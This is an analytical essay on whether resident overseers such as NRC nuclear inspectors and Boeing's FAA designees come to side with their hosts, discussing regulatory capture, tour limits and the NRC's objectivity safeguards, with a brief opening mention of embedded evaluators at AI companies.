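# Do resident overseers side with their hosts? Nuclear inspectors, Boeing's designees and observers in AI labs

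## Resident inspectors, company designees and the meaning of capture

A resident overseer works for months or years inside the organisation they oversee, which is called the host. Nuclear inspectors do this at American power plants, and bank examiners do it at large banks. Some employees of aircraft manufacturers have a similar role, checking their own company's designs for the government. Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies on similar terms, in what they call embedded assessments.

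The arrangement exists because a distant overseer misses things. An overseer who visits twice a year sees what the host has prepared and reads what it has chosen to write down, while one who is there every day hears about a repair that went badly and can go and look at it. But a resident overseer also depends on the host's staff for information, sees them more often than colleagues from their own organization, and may come to think about problems the way the staff do. Overseers need both access to what happens and enough distance to judge it, and most ways of increasing one reduce the other.

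### A government inspector and a company engineer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, began stationing its own employees at nuclear plants in 1978. It calls them resident inspectors, and it calls the company that runs the plant the licensee. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two residents, who typically live in the surrounding community. On an ordinary day, a resident visits the control room and reads the operators' logbook. Residents also watch tests and repairs, check that the licensee has properly fixed the problems it has recorded, and hear safety concerns from plant workers. Some residents worked in the nuclear industry before joining the NRC.

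An NRC staff member told CNN that the agency's inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems. The staff member was judging their own agency, but the remark describes the programme's purpose fairly well. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced a 38% cut in baseline inspection hours, the routine inspections that every plant receives. Two residents stay at each operating plant, and their work allows the agency to send fewer and smaller teams from its regional offices. The NRC will then probably rely more on the residents for what it knows about each plant.

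The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, relies on designees, private people or organisations that it authorises to make certification findings on its behalf. Since 2005 the main scheme for companies has been the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a manufacturer such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the members of Boeing's unit were called authorized representatives. A typical task is to review the inspections and tests of a new component and decide whether it meets the FAA's requirements.

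American certification depends on separating the manufacturer's job of showing that a design complies with the rules from the FAA's job of deciding whether it does. An authorized representative, or designee, does the FAA's job while employed by the manufacturer. The FAA delegates this work because its own staff is small and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigative report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, put the designees' share at more than 90% of certification activities in many instances. The investigators also found a 2012 Boeing presentation about avoiding a newer rule on cockpit alerts. It listed "buy-in" from the authorized representatives among the things the programme needed. A company would more usually speak this way about its own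 departments than about a regulator, but the representatives were Boeing employees as well as the FAA's delegates.

A resident inspector starts as an outsider who may become an insider after years at one plant, whereas a Boeing designee is an insider from the first day. Rotation, which moves overseers to another host after a set time, addresses the resident's problem but does little about the designee's, since a Boeing engineer who moves to another aircraft programme still works for Boeing. The designees' independence depended instead on the FAA's review of their work and their own sense of duty to the agency. A lack of rotation therefore does not by itself explain what went wrong in the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

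Four features show the difference, and they also apply to bank examiners and to evaluators in an AI company. The first is who employs and pays the overseer, because an employer can reward and punish. The second is length of stay, because overseers take time both to learn about the host and to grow attached to it. The third is who controls access, which determines how much an overseer can see without the host's goodwill. The fourth is whether anyone has a duty to act on the findings, because without that duty even a fully independent overseer achieves nothing.

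| | NRC resident inspector | Boeing authorized representative |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs and pays the overseer | The NRC | Boeing |
| How long the overseer stays | A limited tour at one plant | No rotation to other companies |
| Who controls access | The NRC, whose licensees must admit its inspectors | Boeing, as the employer |
| Who must act on the findings | The licensee must correct the problem; the NRC decides on enforcement | The FAA, which reviews designees' work according to risk and issues the certificate |

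In September 2025 the NRC's commissioners approved an increase in the limit on a resident inspector's time at one site, from seven years to ten, because the agency had trouble filling the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

### What capture means

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees at the public's expense. People have long used the word on thin evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the young Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney wrote that such a commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that the railroads had captured early American regulators. Carpenter and Moss, who edited the 2014 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that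 the letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

Carpenter and Moss define capture much more strictly. Regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the industry, and the industry must have brought this about through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate a shift away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because mistakes, bureaucratic drift or coincidence could have the same result. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are the more common error.

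Requiring intent is a problem when judging resident overseers, because an inspector might come to share the plant's point of view over eight years without anyone at the plant planning it or even noticing. The public would be just as badly served. Only the looser definition counts this as capture, so under the strict one, a finding that "there was no capture" may only mean that nobody proved intent.

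Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or entirely replaced. A resident who is lenient about a plant's minor problems but still reports a major one is weakly captured, and removing that resident might make things worse.

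Capture can be material or social. Material capture works through money, jobs or other rewards and penalties. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it regulates, or an inspector may hope for a better-paid job with the host. A cooling-off period, during which a former overseer may not work for the former host, is a defence against the second. Carpenter and Moss list threats separately from implicit bribes, since the prospect of political or legal retaliation can deter a regulator who wants to serve the public.

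Cultural capture can happen without bribes or threats. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American bank regulators so often agreed with the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes three routes. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they regard as members of their own group, from people of higher status, or from people in their social networks. The routes often overlap, but each can operate alone. For example, an inspector who feels no loyalty to the plant may still find it unpleasant to write up a neighbour.

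Most of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments and other studies on people who aren't regulators. In one, trainees on a Swiss army officers' course trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although platoons were assigned at random. In another, supermarket cashiers adjusted their pace to the productivity of colleagues who sat behind them and could see them work, but only if their shifts overlapped enough for them to meet often. Resident overseers work under much the same conditions, watched by the same people day after day. But neither study measured whether anyone became more lenient about safety violations.

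Kwak's evidence from regulation itself is thinner. The most vivid piece is a story from 2010, when staff preparing the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another of the institution's offices mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the institution's regular regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak explains that the main regulator of a large bank typically keeps a group of its employees on site, and takes the remark as a sign of where such people feel they belong. That may be right, but the person may have meant only that they worked in the building.

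If Kwak reads the remark correctly, it illustrates identification, which means coming to see oneself as one of the host's people and to judge by the host's standards. Identification is narrower than cultural capture, which also includes deference to the host's prestige and reluctance to upset its staff. It is also the form that overseers find hardest to notice in themselves, because they have adopted the host's standards and their conclusions feel like honest judgement. Outsiders also have trouble detecting it. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that data on the social ties between regulators and industry are hard to find.

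### Other reasons for silence

Suppose a backup pump fails a test at a nuclear plant and the resident reports nothing. The resident may be ignorant of the test or of what its result meant. Plant staff may have deceived the resident by altering the record. Or the resident may know that the pump is unfit but fear the trouble a report would bring. In none of these cases has the resident taken the host's side. A different resident might stay quiet in the hope of a job with the licensee, which is material capture, or might have worked beside the plant's engineers so long as to share their view that such a pump is good enough. Sometimes the resident is right that the pump is good enough.

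All of these look the same from outside, because no report appears, but they call for different remedies. A new inspector may notice a habit that the old one had stopped seeing, but will know less about the pump. Protection against retaliation helps an overseer who is frightened, but not one who sincerely agrees with the host. Better access to original records helps against deception.

Fear is the least distinct of these categories because it overlaps with material capture. If an overseer changes their findings because the host threatens them, that is capture by penalty. But an overseer can also fear a superior at their own agency, or being wrong in public. Even when the host causes the fear, a frightened overseer still knows what should go in the report, unlike one who identifies with the host.

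The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which Boeing's designees had not passed important safety information to the FAA. The committee's explanation was that nothing required them to, though an outsider could easily have concluded that they had sided with their employer. It also found that designees had tried to raise key issues inside Boeing, which they would have had little reason to do if they had fully adopted the company's view. According to the committee, 39% of the designees in an internal Boeing survey of November 2016 said they had experienced "undue pressure", meaning interference by the company with their judgement when acting for the FAA. The survey figure doesn't show how many gave way.

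### Objectivity, and hostility as a failure

The NRC expects its inspectors to avoid hostility towards a plant as well as capture by it. *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, defines objectivity as conduct "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards a licensee or its employees. An inspector who writes up trivial faults out of irritation fails this standard, as does one who overlooks serious faults out of friendship. The chapter dates from March 2025, and the NRC (2026) still listed it as current in August.

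The definition also ties objectivity to patterns in what inspectors do, so managers don't have to guess at anyone's feelings or treat one friendly conversation or harsh report as proof. They can check whether an inspector independently verifies what the licensee says, or whether the facts support the findings.

Managers can probably spot a hostile inspector more easily than an indulgent one. The manual tells them to draw on feedback from the licensee, among other sources, and a licensee has reason to complain about hostility but not about indulgence. The manual does require managers to check adverse comments before acting on them, but this doesn't help them notice indulgence that the licensee never reports.

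### Four remedies

People who agree that resident overseers can lose their independence still disagree about what to do. Some would limit how long inspectors stay, because they think attachment to the host grows with time. Others would keep experienced inspectors in place, because those who leave take their knowledge of the host with them, and an inspector who does not understand the plant is easy to mislead. For designees, some want to take overseers off the company payroll, arguing that no safeguard can make an employee independent of an employer. Others would keep the company's experts and protect them from pressure, arguing that they know the product better than any government engineer could. These are separate questions, so a person could consistently want longer tours for nuclear inspectors and an end to company-paid designees at Boeing.

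## The case for limiting how long an inspector stays

Before 1978 the NRC inspected reactors from five regional offices. An operating plant typically received about two inspections a month, each lasting a few days, after which the inspectors returned to the office to write their reports. Volgenau (1977), in *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, estimated that they spent only about 25% of their time inspecting on site. While on site, they mostly read documents. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, estimated that they spent roughly a fifth of their on-site time watching people work. Together, these estimates imply that an inspector spent about 5% of working time watching anyone operate, test or repair a reactor. For most of the work inspectors did not see, the NRC had to trust the licensee's records.

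### Why the NRC moved inspectors to the plants

From June 1974 to October 1976 the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tried moving two inspectors close to the plants they inspected, with each covering two sites. The inspectors spent more time on site and came to know the plants better, and the agency detected no loss of objectivity. But a trial of two people over about two years could have missed a fairly serious problem.

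Volgenau, who directed the NRC's inspection office, then had his staff compare five arrangements by estimating what each would require in 1981 and how much it would endanger inspectors' objectivity.

| Arrangement | Inspection office staff | Cost ($ million) | Hours on site (thousands) | Risk to objectivity, in the study's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors travel from regional offices | 925 | 43.1 | 175 | Small |
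| Some inspectors live near clusters of plants | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220 | Greater than for regional inspectors |
| Inspectors work full time at each plant | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375 | Greatest |
| Inspectors are present day and night at operating plants | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825 | Lower, because inspectors have each other's company |
| Full-time inspectors, plus one always in each control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320 | Possible, through constant work beside the operators |

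The office recommended full-time inspectors at each plant, and the commissioners approved the plan in June 1977. The plan would more than double inspectors' hours on site for about 30% more money. Round-the-clock inspection would have doubled those hours again, but few important activities happen at night, and according to the study, good inspectors were unlikely to stay in such a dull job.

The NRC therefore chose the arrangement that its own staff considered the most dangerous to objectivity. A round-the-clock team would be at the plant far more than a lone resident, but the study reasoned that its members would have other inspectors to talk to, which would discourage them from growing too familiar with the licensee. A lone resident might find professional and social company only among the licensee's employees.

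Before the NRC had any permanent residents, Volgenau proposed several ways to keep them objective. Residents would have good careers within the NRC, giving them less reason to please anyone else. The agency would check their backgrounds and review their work closely, and teams from elsewhere would inspect the same plants. The NRC would also transfer residents routinely, and sooner if they had clearly lost objectivity.

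In *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, Callan (1997), then the NRC's top staff official, counted 20 inspectors in the first group, in 1978. Greher and colleagues, writing closer to the time, counted only eight residents on site at the end of September and 18 by the end of December. As the agency had hoped, residents spent more of their time inspecting, about 53% of their working hours between October 1978 and June 1979, roughly double the share for regional inspectors.

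### Congress's worry and the first limit

The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce let the NRC's plans go ahead but warned that an inspector who worked at a reactor might lose objectivity by becoming too familiar with the operator. The committee said it was not questioning any inspector's character. It considered some loss of objectivity a "natural outgrowth" of residents seeing more of the licensee's staff than of their own colleagues. It also doubted that any one person could know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and it asked the NRC to report back.

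Greher and colleagues wrote the reply that the NRC sent to Congress in March 1980. The agency would choose mature, experienced inspectors, warn them in training about losing objectivity, and not send anyone to a plant whose operator had recently employed them. A code of conduct would restrict their dealings with the licensee, and their supervisors would telephone them almost every working day. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had also decided to put at least two residents at every operating site. Other agencies with resident inspectors had consistently recommended having a peer on site, and Greher and colleagues thought this might be the most effective protection. But they admitted that many of the second residents were junior recruits from utilities or the Navy with no NRC experience, and so not true peers.

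The NRC also limited how long an inspector could stay at one site. Greher and colleagues reported a limit of three to five years, set because inspectors seemed more likely to lose objectivity on longer assignments. Callan reported three years, and the NRC has changed the limit several times since 1981.

The choice of three years was based on the opinions of experienced people. A contractor, Teknekron Research, interviewed 33 NRC staff in the regional offices and at headquarters, and most considered three years about right. They thought that a shorter tour would be unfair to residents' families and waste what the residents had learned about the plant, and that a longer one would make it harder to keep an inspector objective and fresh. The eight residents it interviewed gave similar reasons but preferred three to five years.

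Nobody had clear evidence that a resident had lost objectivity. A few NRC staff believed that residents were reporting fewer violations than regional inspectors, and took this as a bad sign. Greher and colleagues replied that the difference was hard to interpret, since a resident who persuades a plant to follow the rules will also have fewer violations to report. By the autumn of 1979 the residents also had little more than 23 years of experience between them, so a danger that builds up over a long posting would hardly have had time to appear.

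The staff disagreed about whether the danger existed. Some thought residents would almost inevitably lose objectivity because they were cut off from their colleagues and surrounded by people hostile to the NRC. Others saw no danger because residents had no incentive to be less objective than regional inspectors. That is a good reason to doubt material capture, but not cultural capture.

### How familiarity could bias an honest inspector

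The strongest argument for a time limit is that there are several ways an honest, competent inspector can come to favour the plant, even when nobody there is trying to corrupt them.

One reason a resident inspector can become lenient is that he or she depends on plant staff for information. A resident is a generalist among specialists and often needs someone to explain why a valve was closed or what an unusual reading means. Teknekron interviewed 62 utility employees, many of whom said they would tell an inspector more than the question required if they found the inspector personable and interested in the larger safety issues. Every harsh report about a small fault puts some of that goodwill at risk, even if nobody threatens to withhold anything, so the inspector may let small faults go in order to keep hearing about large ones. This could sometimes be the right decision for safety, but it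 lets the relationship influence which rules the inspector enforces.

Residents also speak for the plant. Licensees told Teknekron that a resident could explain their technical problems to NRC headquarters better than they could themselves. The NRC counted this as a benefit, and it probably was one, since headquarters learned more about how its rules worked in practice. But regularly presenting the plant's problems to headquarters also gives a resident a lot of practice in seeing them from the plant's side. Some residents said that plant staff found them useful in persuading managers to replace old equipment. The Volgenau study had warned that residents might be drawn into the licensee's decisions, and a resident who has helped to choose a repair is poorly placed to criticise it later.

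A resident's sense of what is normal can also drift. In 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 21 residents about their work. According to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, one of them gave the example of inspecting a plant for cleanliness, which raises the question "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" The resident thought that seeing other plants helped to answer it. An inspector who sees only one plant will tend to compare it with itself. A puddle under a pump stands out in the first week. By the third year the inspector has seen dozens of puddles that led to nothing and may no longer think of a puddle as a fault, even if conditions at the plant have not changed.

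Kwak's account of cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships, explains how the social side of the job could add to this. On identity, he draws on the theory that people belong to several groups at once and behave according to whichever membership is most prominent at the time. A resident is a federal official, but also an engineer, perhaps a Navy veteran, and a neighbour of people who work at the plant. The first residents spent about 95% of their working time on site, and their main contact with the rest of the NRC was by telephone. They therefore had more reason to think of themselves as engineers than as federal officials.

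Kwak also points to the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling and whose inspectors had much more in common with the people they inspected. One of its employees in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. They came from the same towns as the companies' staff, and some had been friends with them all their lives. A time limit would have done little about friendships that began before the inspectors took the job. The NRC's refusal to send inspectors to plants run by their recent employers is a better defence in that case.

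Kwak describes an experiment on status in which researchers gave some participants "stars", apparently for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. In a later bargaining game unrelated to the quiz, other players offered the starred participants more money. People also copy those they admire, especially when they cannot easily work out the answer themselves. Kwak therefore expects cultural capture to matter most where the issues are complex and the agency has little capacity to study them. He later told ProMarket, an online magazine, that it is most likely in industries that are very technical and that people regard as the future. Nuclear power is clearly technical, though people may not regard it as the future.

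Congress worried that resident inspectors had limited knowledge and that they might lose their objectivity. The NRC answered these worries separately, with specialists from the regional offices to supplement the residents' knowledge and rules to protect their objectivity. But the two worries are connected, because an inspector who cannot check a calculation has to decide whether to trust the person who made it. That person is often an engineer the inspector has worked with for years and who has usually been right. Relying on such an engineer is sensible most of the time, which makes it hard to notice when the inspector is doing it too much.

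To show how relationships can sway people, Kwak cites the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who met senior US Treasury officials in 2009 and came away more sympathetic to them. Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak went to a similar meeting and noted that the only material benefit was cookies. A resident inspector attends such meetings for years. Kwak also cites Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two scholars of regulation, who suggest that regulators may cooperate with firms simply to avoid conflict at work. A resident who writes up a maintenance supervisor will see the same supervisor the next day and soon need something from them.

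These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not all support a time limit. In experiments, people favour members of their own group very soon after being assigned to it, and a single meeting was enough to affect Waldman. If an inspector becomes biased in the first month, moving them after three years is much too late. The case for a limit depends on the bias continuing to grow. Drifting standards and personal loyalties probably do grow with time, and the study of supermarket cashiers mentioned earlier suggests that frequent contact matters. But Kwak's evidence does not show whether an inspector's sixth year is more dangerous than their third.

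Kwak argues that cultural capture shouldn't be ignored just because it is hard to prove, since rules against bribery would leave every other kind of influence untouched. The same argument favours a fixed limit on how long an inspector stays. Because the limit applies to every inspector, the agency doesn't have to prove that one has become biased, or accuse anyone. This matters most when residents come to identify with their hosts, because they may not notice it themselves.

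A limit can also help when nobody is biased. Callan argued that rotation lets the NRC see a plant through a fresh "set of eyes", and that this also benefits the licensee. Two fair inspectors with different experience will notice different things. A resident who expects a successor also has some reason to be careful, because the successor will see any problem left behind.

### Safeguards besides the limit

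The NRC has never relied on the limit alone. Its oldest protections restrict inspectors' social lives. In 1980 residents could not share a car to work with plant employees, ride the licensee's bus or attend its social events. The rules extended to their families, which was hard on people in small towns where the utility might be the main employer. The NRC's copy of the GAO report includes a chapter of the agency's manual on conduct, which forbade inspectors to eat out or go to places of entertainment with a licensee, even if they paid their own way, though they could accept a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. It also told them not to become "overly friendly", but did not require them to give up existing friendships.

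Rules like these work best against visible favours. GAO described an inspector whom the NRC suspended for 30 days without pay after he accepted free tickets from a utility employee. He was based in a regional office and was not a resident. The rules are less useful against respect or sympathy, which can develop entirely during working hours.

They may even worsen residents' isolation from the NRC, which Greher and colleagues regarded as a cause of lost objectivity in its own right. A resident who must avoid the neighbours and rarely sees other inspectors has few people to talk to except plant staff. The NRC tried to compensate with regular meetings of residents and a second inspector at each site, but some isolation remained. In 2013 the agency's inspector general surveyed 144 residents, of whom 79 replied. *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014) reports that most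 respondents felt adequately supported overall, but only 51% agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. Some described headquarters as slow or hard to reach. The survey did not measure objectivity, but a resident who waits weeks for an answer from headquarters has a good reason to ask the plant's engineers instead.

The NRC also tells supervisors what to look for. In 1980 they listened for phrases such as "my licensee". By June 1986 the agency had a manual chapter on objectivity, also included with the GAO report, in which it dismissed such pronouns as trivial and listed other warning signs. One was a resident who became protective of the licensee when the NRC criticised it. Another was an unexplained change in the number or severity of reported violations while the plant's performance stayed the same. Supervisors had to review and document each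 inspector's objectivity every year.

Much of this remains in the March 2025 chapter. The NRC still requires the yearly written review. Supervisors should talk to their residents several times a week, and must observe each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable. When they visit, they are to tour the plant, talk to its managers and consider whether the resident has described it accurately. They should also watch how plant staff respond to the resident's questions. Every resident must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, which gives them a second plant to compare with their own.

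The requirement for site visits seems to have weakened. Under the 1986 chapter, supervisors were to visit each site at least once a quarter, while under the 2025 chapter they are to visit one of their sites each quarter. A supervisor with several plants could follow the newer rule and still not see a particular plant for most of a year. Telephone calls cannot fully replace a visit, because the supervisor hears about the plant from the inspector whose judgement is in question.

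NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect on 29 June, changed the rules for residents at plants that process the most sensitive nuclear material, but not at power reactors. It raised the maximum tour from seven years to ten and added the yearly week at another site. It also says that residents should not normally return to the same plant after working elsewhere, so they usually cannot start a second tour there. However, some of these plants have only one resident. At those plants the NRC has lengthened the tour without the protection that Greher and colleagues thought might be the most effective, and a week away each year is a small substitute for a second resident who is there every day.

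### Could a supervisor tell?

Suppose a resident has gradually come to share the plant engineers' view that a worn backup pump is good enough. The resident still checks the pump in person, takes independent readings, and comes in at night when something goes wrong. The resident's reports are accurate and moderately worded. This resident shows almost none of the signs on the supervisor's list, because the bias is in how much wear the resident now accepts.

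The signs are more useful for noticing cruder problems, such as a resident who never checks what the licensee says or who gets angry whenever headquarters criticises the plant. But a resident who identifies with the plant would often just fail to make some findings, which leaves a supervisor nothing to review. A change in standards would probably appear first in how the resident treats small faults, and the 2025 chapter forbids inspectors to track or chart minor issues. There may be good reasons for that rule, such as keeping attention on serious hazards, but it removes one place where a supervisor might have seen the change.

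Agreement with management is a more doubtful sign of objectivity. Under the 1986 chapter, an objective inspector judged the significance of events "in general agreement with" regional management and supported the agency's final decisions. This makes some sense if the regional office is stricter than the plant, because a resident who keeps taking the plant's side will stand out. It fails if the regional office is too lenient, because agreeing with the agency doesn't show that the agency is right. A resident who has adopted the plant's standards will then look objective, while one who insists that the pump is dangerous will look biased.

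The NRC left some room for dissent. The 1986 chapter allowed an inspector to support a solution that the licensee also favoured if the technical facts justified it. Under the 2025 chapter, supervisors are to consider differences of opinion that have technical merit, but also whether inspectors follow the agency's positions and avoid "personal interpretations and opinions". There are good reasons for inspectors to apply rules consistently, and a licensee could fairly complain if they did not. But consistency differs from objectivity, and a supervisor who confuses them could mistake an inspector's obedience for independence.

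Several NRC staff took part in periodic reviews of each licensee's performance. If none of them commented on the resident's objectivity, the 1986 chapter also treated this as a sign that the resident remained objective. They might well have noticed open favouritism, but they were less likely to notice a slow change in standards, particularly since the resident was often one of the main contributors to the review.

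Another inspector who looks at the same equipment is more likely to notice if a resident has become too lenient. A second resident can do this, unless both have been there long enough to become lenient. Visiting teams can too, although by 1980 the NRC's special appraisal teams had not yet tried to assess inspectors' objectivity directly. A successor stays long enough to learn the plant but has not spent years getting used to it. A fixed limit ensures that someone else eventually inspects the equipment, which is probably the strongest reason to have one. But the newcomer must know enough about that equipment to tell whether the last resident was too lenient or understood it better.

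## The case against fixed time limits

A new resident inspector brings a fresh perspective but does not yet know the plant. In November 1983 GAO argued that the drawbacks of the NRC's plan to move every resident at least once every five years would outweigh the benefit of that fresh perspective. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to move because it feared that many would resign. GAO recommended that the agency encourage moves without requiring them and find other ways to check that inspectors stayed objective.

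### GAO's evidence

From October 1982 to July 1983, GAO's auditors interviewed 21 residents and spoke to former inspectors, six electric utilities and three citizen groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists. They covered all five NRC regions, but otherwise chose inspectors who were available and plants that were easy to reach, rather than choosing at random. The residents also had a personal stake in the question, since a fixed time limit would require them to move.

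Most of the residents said they had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at their current plant. American reactors have no standard design, and each utility writes its own procedures, so experience at one plant is only partly useful at the next. Some residents added that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems. This may be the best argument for long tours. A sticking valve in March and a mislabelled pump in October mean little separately, but an inspector who remembers both may realise that the maintenance department is skipping checks. A successor can read the old reports, but they will not contain everything the last inspector noticed.

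GAO also expected forced moves to drive inspectors out of the agency. Its main evidence was a memo from November 1980, in which the head of the NRC's inspection office reported losing 17% of reactor operations inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training. Most of those who left worked in regional offices and had been ordered to move to a plant or expected to be. But they had learned about the move only after taking their jobs. A resident with a fixed term would know from the start that the post would end in five years, and the NRC had no experience of how many people would quit under those terms.

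Of the 32 inspectors the NRC sent to plants in the programme's first year, only nine were still at their original sites when GAO reported. Fourteen had moved voluntarily to other NRC jobs, three had retired and six had resigned. Nearly three-quarters had therefore left within about five years without being forced to. A five-year limit would have affected only about nine of these inspectors, though they were presumably the ones who knew their plants best.

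Moving was also expensive for the inspectors. The NRC estimated that a resident would lose about $7,700 on average, because federal allowances did not cover the full cost of selling one house and buying another when mortgage rates were high. The agency asked Congress for permission to pay more, which would have raised its annual relocation bill from about $600,000 to between $880,000 and $1.4 million, but Congress refused. This is a serious objection to making inspectors move at their own expense, but a weaker one to time limits themselves, since the government could have paid. It later paid more. Callan lists better moving benefits from 1984, help with selling homes from 1987, and bonuses of 10% to 25% of salary after a 1994 review.

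Finally, GAO noted that Canada had kept two residents at each of its nuclear plants for about 20 years without forcing them to move, and that its regulator had not identified any potential case of lost objectivity. GAO added that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem either.

These findings are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and GAO acknowledged that the NRC's tests were limited. If ten out of a hundred residents had become too lenient, and a supervisor had a 5% chance of noticing each one, the agency would have about a 60% chance of finding no cases. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The Canadian record has the same weakness unless the regulator there was looking much harder.

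GAO proposed replacing the deadline with measures that some regional offices already used. Supervisors would visit monthly instead of quarterly, residents would occasionally spend about two weeks at another plant, and each resident would get a new supervisor every three years. All three would add a second opinion without losing the resident's knowledge. Changing supervisors is the least convincing measure, because a new supervisor would know the plant even less well than the old one and would rely more on the resident's account.

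### Why the limit kept changing

The NRC accepted GAO's recommendation in January 1984, which was one of five changes to the limit since the programme began.

| Year | Longest tour | Main reasons the NRC gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Three years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | Five years | High turnover; no objectivity problem found; a second resident at many sites |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would cost the agency experienced inspectors |
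| 1988 | Five years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other NRC offices |
| 1998 | Seven years | The budget |
| 2025 | Ten years | Trouble filling posts |

Four of the five changes loosened the limit. The agency considered bias in 1981 and 1984, but its evidence was that it knew of no cases. Only the 1988 decision tightened the limit. Callan says managers made that decision after four more years of experience, but mentions no inspector who had become biased and no study of the question.

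The 1998 change began as a way to save money. In August 1997 the commissioners approved a budget that suspended the five-year rule for two years, saving $1.75 million, and a footnote suggested that the suspension could also serve as a pilot for longer stays. In 1998 they made seven years the maximum for all new assignments. Hoyle (1998), the commission's secretary, recorded the reason as "the realities of the budget situation" and added that five years could return if future budgets allowed. The pilot had been running for less than a year, so it could not have shown much about what happens to inspectors between their fifth and seventh years.

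In 2025, the NRC's staff concluded that existing safeguards were good enough to detect any loss of objectivity on longer tours (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). They were judging the same kind of supervision that GAO had called limited, although the NRC has added to it since. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) voted for a ten-year limit because having to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill, and did not mention objectivity. When the commissioners approved the change, they also ordered a later review of whether it had worked. Safford recorded that the review should cover recruitment and retention. The commissioners did not ask anyone to check whether residents in their ninth year inspect differently from those in their third.

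None of the reasons given for these changes includes such a comparison. Supporters of a short limit had no better evidence than supporters of a long one, and in practice the NRC mostly based its decisions on money and vacancies.

### What a longer tour gains

The learning time GAO describes takes up a larger share of a shorter tour. If an inspector needs 18 months to learn a plant and is fully proficient afterwards, the inspector is proficient for half of a three-year tour.

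| Time to learn the plant | 3-year tour | 5-year tour | 7-year tour | 10-year tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 67% | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| 18 months | 50% | 70% | 79% | 85% |
| 24 months | 33% | 60% | 71% | 80% |

The gains shrink as tours get longer. If learning takes 18 months, extending a tour from three years to five raises the share of it left after learning by 20 percentage points. Going from five to seven adds about nine points, and from seven to ten about six. GAO's argument was therefore strong against the original three-year limit, but it supports the 2025 change much less.

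The calculation is crude, since an inspector is already useful in the sixth month. More importantly, it assumes that familiarity does no harm. If an inspector's standards start to slip after five years at one plant, any tour of five years or more includes only 3.5 years in which the inspector is both proficient and still strict. Those years make up 70% of a five-year tour, 50% of a seven-year tour and 35% of a ten-year tour. Nobody has shown that standards slip after five years, or after any other period, but the best length for a tour depends almost entirely on whether they do.

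The NRC can also reduce the loss of expertise from rotation by sending the new inspector before the old one leaves. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter that has governed power reactor inspections since July, allows the two to overlap for up to 12 months. Until this year, the maximum for senior residents, who lead the NRC's office at each plant, was six months. If the newcomer needs 18 months to learn the plant and spends 12 of them beside a proficient predecessor, the post lacks a proficient inspector for only six months at each handover. On seven-year tours, the post would then have a proficient inspector about 92% of the time, compared with 85% on ten-year tours with no overlap. The agency would need enough recruits and would have to pay two people for one post during the overlap, but it would keep most of the knowledge that a long tour protects and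 still bring in someone new.

### How many inspectors reach the limit

A limit affects only inspectors who would otherwise stay longer. In November 1997, when the limit was still five years, Callan found that residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. Both figures had fallen since 1994.

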